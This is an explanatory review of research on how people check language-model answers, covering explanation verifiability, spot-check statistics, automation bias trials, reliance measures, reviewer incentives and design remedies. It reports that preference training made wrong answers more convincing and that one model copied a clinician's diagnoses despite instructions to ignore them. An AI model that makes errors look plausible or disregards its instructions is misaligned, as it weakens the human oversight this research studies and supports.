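Models usually explain their answers, and reading the explanation is the check that takes the least effort. This check is worthwhile only if the explanation makes wrong answers look wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called error verifiability.

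They first show a rater each answer without its explanation and ask whether it is right. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater missed, wrong answers that the rater spotted, right answers that the rater doubted, and right answers that the rater accepted. A rater then judges the answers with their explanations. The score is the share judged correctly in each group, averaged over the four:

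$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{wrong, missed}} + v_{\text{wrong, spotted}} + v_{\text{right, doubted}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right)$$

The groups count equally so that a rater can't score well just by trusting a good model. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time. But that rater misjudges every wrong answer, so their score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, the same as random guessing.

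By this measure, better models don't give more useful explanations. Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions, with three other models as raters, and the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores. They also followed two smaller models through training. One gained up to 56 percentage points in accuracy on school arithmetic problems, while its verifiability hardly changed. After the stage that trains a model on people's preferences between answers, its explanations revealed only 60 percent of the wrong answers that the rater had missed, down from 72 percent before. This fits the earlier argument that rewarding answers people like makes errors more plausible. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

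The researchers also tried the test on 19 undergraduates, with 40 competition-style mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of the answers correctly without the explanations and 80.9 percent with them. Each student rated eight answers of each kind, so the difference is only four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance. The study provides weak evidence that explanations do harm, but no evidence that they help readers who can solve the problems themselves. Explanations raised the model raters' accuracy from 55 to 85 percent, but only when the models had to judge immediately. When they could reason first, they reached 85 percent without the explanation.

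Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the least confident ones sound unsure, but adding new information did. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, and the stronger model may share some of the first one's errors. Other ways of presenting answers also help people spot mistakes, but a reader with only the explanation should check its steps and claims rather than take them as evidence that the answer is right.

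### Checking part of a long text

A reviewer can check every claim in a ten-claim biography, but a generated report may contain hundreds. A reviewer who checks five of them and finds no errors has learned something about the report, though less than it may seem. Bańka and Chudziak calculated how much a reviewer can learn from such a check.

Suppose half of all texts are reliable and the other half each contain two false claims. Each text has ten claims, and the reviewer checks five at random without misjudging any. A flawed text passes only if both false claims are outside the sample. The chance that the first is outside is 5/10, and the chance that the second is too is then 4/9, so a flawed text passes 22 percent of the time. Out of 200 texts, all 100 reliable ones and about 22 flawed ones pass, so a text that passes has a 100/122, or 82 percent, chance of being reliable.

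If the text has 80 claims, the chance of missing both errors is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88 percent. Of the 200 texts, 188 pass, and a text that passes has only a 53 percent chance of being reliable, up from 50 percent before the check. The reviewer has learned almost nothing from checking five claims.

In general, let n be the number of claims in the text, b the number checked, f the number of false claims in a flawed text, and p the chance beforehand that the text is reliable. Then

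$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

where q is the chance that a flawed text passes. The next table applies this to texts that contain either two false claims or none. Its last two columns show how many clean checks a reviewer needs to be 80 or 90 percent sure that a text is reliable.

| Claims in the text | Flawed texts that pass 5 checks | Chance that a text is reliable after passing | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
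|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

The reviewer has to check about half of the text to be 80 percent sure that it has no false claims, and about two thirds to be 90 percent sure, whatever its length. Rarer errors are even harder to rule out. If a flawed 80-claim text has only one false claim, 80 percent confidence takes 60 checks and 90 percent takes 72. Frequent errors are much easier to find. If a fifth of the claims in a flawed 80-claim text are false, five checks that find no errors are enough for about 76 percent confidence. A few spot checks can therefore identify a very bad text but can't show that a good one is free of errors.

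Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on texts they assembled from two collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or not. The results, 0.820 for ten claims and 0.532 for 80, closely matched the formula's predictions. The test confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real reviewers, because the simulated reviewer used the correct labels and chose claims at random.

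Reviewers make mistakes, which weakens the result further. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent of the false claims she checks, five clean checks of a ten-claim text make her 71 percent sure instead of 82 percent. To reach 90 percent, she has to check all ten claims.

Assuming that half of all texts are reliable, whatever their length, overstates the reliability of long ones. If each claim independently has a 2 percent chance of being false, 82 percent of ten-claim texts are free of errors, but only 20 percent of 80-claim texts are. When the error rate is already known and errors are independent, finding one claim correct gives the reviewer no information about the unchecked claims. Finding five claims correct therefore raises the chance that an 80-claim text is free of errors only from 20 to 22 percent.

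A reviewer who has some idea where the errors are will find more of them by checking there than by sampling at random, though random sampling is still the fairest way to estimate an error rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example of stated confidence, that 80 percent of a model's errors are in the half of its claims it is less confident about. If a text has 80 claims and two errors, a reviewer who checks 40 claims at random misses both errors about 25 percent of the time. If she checks the 40 less confident claims instead, she misses both about 4 percent of the time. If she thought beforehand that two errors and none were equally likely, finding no errors in those 40 makes her 96 percent sure that the text has none, compared with 80 percent after a random check. This works only if a pilot has shown that the model's confidence predicts its errors.

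The formula treats a text as unreliable if it contains a single false claim. That is the right standard for a court filing, where one invented case can discredit the whole document, but it is too strict for someone collecting ideas from a report, since an 80-claim text with two errors is still 97.5 percent accurate. Someone who needs only ten of the 80 claims can also check those ten and delete the rest, instead of making the 53 checks required to be 90 percent sure of the whole text.

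## How checkers come to accept wrong answers

A checker's chance of catching an error depends partly on where the error came from, although the calculations so far treat that chance as fixed. A person who would notice a wrong figure in their own work may accept it if a computer suggested it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

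Researchers knew about the problem long before language models existed. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial process control. She observed that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the job they do worst. Someone who reviews generated text all day has much the same job.

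### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when a generated summary leaves out a contract's termination clause and the reader never looks for one. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or even when other evidence contradicts it. An example is copying a false dissertation title from a generated biography.

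Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error. They had 80 students fly simulated flights on a computer. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, whereas the gauges and map were always right.

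Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction on six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. On the six events without an instruction, students with the aid missed 41 percent, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

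The paper's abstract reports that the students without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the whole task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the totals for what appears to be the same experiment. The aided students responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 and the unaided students to 83.7. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and about 6 fewer on the 12 it didn't. The aid was therefore worth having if every mistake did the same damage, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times the damage of a mistake on the others.

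On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overrating it doesn't explain these errors. People can underrate a tool and still follow it when it is wrong. Students who made more errors tended to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

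Trained pilots did no better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

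### Where the attention goes

Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations: people like shortcuts, they put in less effort when they share a task, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority. If sharing a task reduces effort, adding a second person may not help much. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six silent events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either result.

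In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that errors of omission and commission both come from how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever the aid seems to be handling. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the person gives it even less attention next time. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone doesn't stop it.

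People can also miss evidence while looking straight at it. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss people who had opened all the information they needed and still followed a wrong recommendation, apparently without taking in what they saw. So even if a log shows that a reviewer opened a cited source, she may not have noticed that it differed from the model's output.

Alberdi et al. (2009) think "complacency" is often the wrong explanation for missed events, and that many misses come from the way people make decisions under uncertainty. A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose an alarm catches 94 percent of faults, never sounds falsely, and monitors a machine that has a fault on one day in ten. On a day when the alarm is silent, the chance of a fault is only about 0.7 percent. A busy operator who then looks at something else is making a reasonable choice, though it will sometimes mean missing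 a fault. The choice is much worse if the alarm is less reliable than the operator believes.

### Doctors who received flawed advice

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model gives reasons in fluent prose, and users can ask it questions. Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained professionals would still follow its errors in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

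The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers gave 22 of the doctors recommendations without errors and gave the other 22 recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them. The cases came in random order so that the doctors wouldn't detect a pattern.

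Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

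The effect on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large, because the average includes three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors didn't affect those three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The same reasoning suggests that doctors in the flawed-advice group still chose the right diagnosis in roughly 62 percent of the flawed cases.

Even that larger gap presumably combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, which the control group received on the same three cases. If correct advice added 14 points to a doctor's score on a case and wrong advice subtracted 14, the gap would be 28 points, but wrong advice would account for only half of it. The trial can't separate the two effects because it had no group without AI advice.

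Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial with a different objection, that it may show the effect of wrong information from any source. A senior colleague or an out-of-date textbook might mislead a doctor just as easily, in which case the result would have little to do with automation.

Another control group could settle this. Researchers would give its doctors the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but attribute them to a human specialist. If these doctors scored as badly as those who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, the cause would be misleading information in general. If they scored better, the difference would be due to automation bias. A group given no advice would show how much wrong advice lowers doctors' scores.

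The objection is good, but it concerns the cause of the errors. Someone deciding whether to use a model mostly needs to know whether its errors get past a trained reader, and in this trial many did. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, such as the nudge that the same group later tested on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

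*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure their unaided performance. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made their decisions significantly worse than they were with no advice. So the wrong advice in Qazi's trial probably also left doctors worse off than no advice would have.

Experienced checkers accept fewer wrong answers than inexperienced ones, but they still accept many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when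 it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The AI was simulated, and real products may be wrong much less often.

Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who didn't. A classifier trained to distinguish them did little better than chance, so the specialists evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong, because a doctor can adopt one wrong diagnosis without changing how their notes look overall.

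### Deciding whether to check

A checker can fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes being sceptical of an answer, verifying it, and relying on it. A person may never doubt the answer, doubt it but not check, check but miss the error, or find a reason for concern and use the answer anyway. Nearly all the studies in the review measure reliance, but few measure scepticism, so they often show that people accepted a wrong answer without showing which of these failures led to it.

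In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito, which sounds plausible if one overlooks the word "single". Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

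Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. Under the two-cut-off rule, the first group wastes effort on answers that are safe to trust, and the second accepts answers that it should check. But the participants earned only £0.10 per question, so many had little reason to check anything. They might behave differently when mistakes matter more, as on a tax return.

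Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and friendly than when it was neutral. This is a problem for anyone who judges an answer by how it sounds, because a developer can change a chatbot's tone without changing its accuracy.

Participants who consulted another AI source got more questions right, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This result is compatible with the evidence that models share each other's errors, because the researchers had chosen the wrong answers in advance and another model was not especially likely to repeat them. A second model would probably help less with errors that the first one made by itself.

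In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a model's answers and recorded every click, scroll and keypress while 77 people used the model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They measured over-reliance by how much of the false information ended up in each person's final work.

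People who let few errors through read the task carefully before starting, worked more independently once they had verified an answer, and edited what they pasted. Those who let many through skipped the instructions, copied whole sections at once, and kept going back to the model's answer. Some of them had doubts, but they tried to check the doubtful point only by asking a follow-up question of the same model that had made the error, and then accepted the false information.

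These patterns are correlations, so making people read the instructions wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. Liu and colleagues also encouraged reliance on the model by telling participants to use it and setting time limits they couldn't meet without it, though many offices do something similar.

Surveys suggest that a lot of output goes unchecked. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. Over half said that relying on it too much had led to mistakes at work. The 66 percent could include people who skip the check only when an error would do little damage, so that figure alone isn't alarming.

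Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, and 11 percent said they adjust their trust to the situation. One trusted an answer fully if it was "ok to be wrong" and about 70 to 80 percent if it had to be right. This is close to the rule that more answers are worth checking when an error would do more damage. Eighty-two percent of respondents had heard of hallucinations, yet about half said that experience with them had left their trust unchanged.

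### Trusting too much and failing to tell the difference

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, under-reliance means rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance means doing neither. Over-reliance is easy to measure badly because a person who accepts wrong answers may be too willing to accept answers in general, or may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A study can separate these if it gives people both right and wrong answers and records how many of each they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint sights and sounds, then provides two measures:

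$$\text{sensitivity} = z(R) - z(W) \qquad\qquad \text{leaning} = \frac{z(R) + z(W)}{2}$$

R is the share of right answers a person accepts, and W is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, 98 percent becomes about 2, and shares below 50 percent become negative. Sensitivity is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Leaning is positive for someone inclined to accept answers and negative for someone inclined to reject them.

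The table applies this to four imaginary checkers. The last column gives the share of each checker's decisions that are correct when the model is right 80 percent of the time.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Leaning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Too trusting | 98% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Too suspicious | 50% | 2% | 2 | −1 | 60% |
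| Cannot tell | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The trusting checker and the checker who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones both accept half of the wrong answers, so they would score the same in a study that showed them only wrong answers. But they need different help. The trusting checker can already spot most errors and only has to become more demanding. The other checker lacks knowledge, time or a better check, so becoming more demanding would just make them reject more right answers.

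The trusting checker also makes the most correct decisions overall, so an average score can hide over-reliance. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the trusting checker's mistakes over 100 answers add up to about 102 units of damage, compared with about 44 for the balanced checker. The suspicious checker does almost exactly as well as the balanced one.

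Few studies report results this way. Blanchard and colleagues list one, by Pak and colleagues, who gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed hallucinations with correct answers. The Qazi trial's main result can't show whether the doctors trusted the advice too readily or couldn't identify such subtle errors.

Researchers also need to know what people would have answered without the model. If a fifth of doctors would have made the same wrong diagnosis by themselves, the model didn't cause those doctors' errors. Researchers can ask people for an answer first, then show them the model's answer and count how many switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to accept the model's than they would be in ordinary use.

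Under-reliance has received less attention, but it can be just as harmful. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement, not because they underrated the AI. The same people made less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can neglect to look for evidence when the AI seems sure and still give its prediction too little weight.

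Under-reliance matters more as models improve. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, as described by Medical Economics, discusses evidence that when AI outperforms people, having a person check its work makes the results significantly worse than letting the AI work alone. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after being told that it is more accurate. About 75 percent of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

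### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but each one is more likely to get past the checker. Naito notes that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and that they miss a disproportionate share of them.

Part of the reason is that when the model is rarely wrong, most of a checker's doubts turn out to be mistaken, as in the earlier example. After a run of false alarms, she will sensibly want a stronger reason before she flags anything.

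The size of this effect can be calculated for a checker who has a sensitivity of 2 and is never tired or distracted. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does as much damage as rejecting a right one, and that she always picks the leaning that minimizes total damage. She misses 16 percent of the errors when half the answers are wrong, 38 percent when 20 percent are wrong, and 83 percent when 2 percent are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, she still misses 42 percent of the errors at the 2 percent rate.

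This checker still misses fewer errors with the better model. Of every 100 answers, she accepts about eight wrong ones when the error rate is 20 percent and fewer than two when it is 2 percent. But real people may reduce their effort more than she does, so that more errors get through even though the model has improved. For example, a checker who catches 90 percent of 20 errors misses two, but if the model improves until it makes only three errors and she stops checking, she misses all three.

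Volume makes this worse. Naito writes the number of undetected errors as

$$V \cdot p \cdot (1 - d)$$

where V is the number of outputs, p the chance that each contains an error, and d the chance that the reviewer detects it. A team that reviews 1,000 outputs with a 5 percent error rate and catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 through. If a better model lowers the error rate to 2 percent but the team now has 3,000 outputs to review and catches only 40 percent of the errors, it lets 36 through. Patent offices provide some evidence that time matters here. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

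Experiments may well understate the problem, because researchers need enough errors to analyze. The error rate was 50 percent in the study by Yazan and colleagues, and half the cases in the flawed-advice group of the Qazi trial contained an error. Someone who sees that many mistakes is likely to become suspicious, whereas someone reviewing a current model's work on everyday questions may go days without seeing one.

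### What vigilance costs an employer

Checkers often work for an employer who can't see how carefully they check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed that this makes careful checking more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

Suppose the model is wrong with probability p, and the checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. She catches an error with probability e, at a cost to herself of e²/2. The employer pays her R for each output that turns out to be correct. Her expected gain per output is

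$$R\,[\,1 - p(1-e)\,] - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

This is largest when e equals Rp. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must therefore set R at 0.5/p. R is then 2.5 per output when the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, 25 when it is wrong 2 percent of the time, and 250 when it is wrong 0.2 percent of the time. Her cost of effort is 0.125 in every case.

The bonus has to be so high because the checker earns it almost every time even without checking. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, she gets 99.8 percent of the maximum pay by approving everything. If an uncaught error does damage of 1,000, catching half the errors is worth 1 per output to the employer. That is eight times what the effort costs her, but far too little to fund a bonus of 250.

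Yin and colleagues show that if bonuses rise linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More elaborate schemes might do better, but if they reward only accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer. To avoid this, they propose that the employer plant errors and pay checkers for catching them.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests that a company might rationally delay adopting better AI, accept the occasional failure, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged. Accepting failures is often the right choice, since under the upper cut-off rule people should stop checking once a model is reliable enough. The paradox is a problem when errors are rare but so damaging that checking would still be worthwhile.

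This theory about pay assumes that checkers care only about money and effort, and that they know exactly how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops the second assumption and models workers who misjudge what the AI can do. In that model, whether a better AI improves the joint result depends on how the misjudgement changes the workers' effort.

Many real checkers have other motives. Doctors care about their patients, and a lawyer who files an invented case can lose money and reputation. Yin and colleagues assume that payments can't be negative, so their proofs don't cover fines larger than a checker's pay. In the example above, a fine of 250 for each uncaught error would produce the same effort as a bonus of 250 for each correct output. But the checker would pay the fine on only one output in 1,000, an average of 0.25 per output, which the employer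 could easily add to her wages. Such a fine can work only if the errors are discovered and the checker is able to pay.

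## Helping a checker catch more errors

Bonuses and fines can make checkers try harder, but they don't show where the errors are. Researchers have tested more direct kinds of help, such as having people commit to an answer first, showing them sources, and marking doubtful text. The best kind leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Many remedies just make people more suspicious, so they reject more answers, both right and wrong. In signal detection terms, this changes a checker's bias but not her sensitivity.

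Suspicion alone can still be worthwhile if errors do enough damage. Suppose a remedy lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept by w and the share of right answers they accept by r. If the model is wrong with probability e, and V and D are the value of a right answer and the damage from a wrong one, the remedy pays (ignoring the extra effort) when

$$e\,w\,D > (1-e)\,r\,V$$

If w and r are equal and the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the harm from a wrong answer has to be more than nine times the benefit of a right one. The required ratio rises as models improve.

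### Committing to an answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such steps with 199 people who received AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing an answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

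When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64 percent of people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it, compared with 48 percent of people who had a forcing step. The forcing step raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent. People without any AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the forcing step recovered less than half of the correct answers lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

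Over all the questions, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 percent of the time) as without it (56 percent). These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of people who chose correctly from about 72 to 67 percent. That drop is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, w is 0.16 and r is 0.05. If V and D are equal, the gain and loss from forcing roughly cancel at the AI's 25 percent error rate. At a 5 percent error rate, they would cancel only if a wrong answer did about six times as much damage as a right one does good.

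Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient, but only high scorers also became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

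Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns of "alert fatigue" among physicians. People who must repeat a step for every output can easily start clicking through it without thinking.

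### Whether the person or the model goes first

Checkers who write down their own answer before seeing the model's might be less prone to anchoring, the psychologists' term for being drawn towards an answer already seen. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the order with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group wrote their diagnoses first and pasted them into the system with the case. The system could then produce a table comparing their diagnoses with the model's, with a critique of each.

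Clinicians who saw the model's answers first averaged 85 percent. Those who answered first averaged 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the model's answers. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but on final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the model's answers first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is evidence against always having people answer first, at least with a model that scores about as well alone as the clinicians did with its help.

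The trial doesn't show which order catches more errors, because it didn't measure how often clinicians accepted wrong advice. The closest evidence is that, in the group that answered first, scores for diagnoses and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent after clinicians saw the model's answer. An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant benefit. The custom instructions may explain the difference, but more of the earlier participants had also never used generative AI.

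The model was prone to anchoring too. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had been given the clinician's answer, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. The model sometimes copied the answer even when instructed to disregard it. A checker who includes her own view when asking for a second opinion may therefore get that view back. She can avoid this by writing her answer down where the model has no access to it.

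### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation gives the checker something to test, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

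| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Sensitivity, calculated here from the acceptance rates, starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

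Giving people sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations alone led them to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Even so, someone using a good model may want both sources and explanations. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, adding explanations to sources is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

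Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When people did click, they rejected 37 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 24 percent when they had links but ignored them. They also accepted more of the right answers, 82 percent compared with 75 percent, and took about twice as long. People who click may already be more careful, so clicking may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. The links were also real and mostly accurate. A model that invents its sources could easily make people more trusting without helping them check.

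Contradictions in an explanation are another clue that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted these three answers 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations, though careful reading alone would have been enough to reject all three.

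Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to get more people to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and each came with two evidence documents that people could open on the same screen. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants chose to use 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 1.

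That is much better than in the experiment with Theta, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Warren and colleagues let people choose "do more research" instead of giving an answer of their own, and every participant had the evidence, so there was no comparison group without it. Written explanations made no significant difference to which verdicts people used, but they made people less thorough. When people had no real explanation, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent when they had one.

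Explanations work best when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they did this. For an answer about a contract, a page number makes checking that easy, but a fluent paragraph about why the answer must be right usually doesn't.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

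With the one-sided argument, people accepted 74 percent of right answers, up from 60, and 58 percent of wrong ones, up from 54. Only the version with arguments on both sides clearly improved both figures, to 68 percent of right answers and 47 percent of wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

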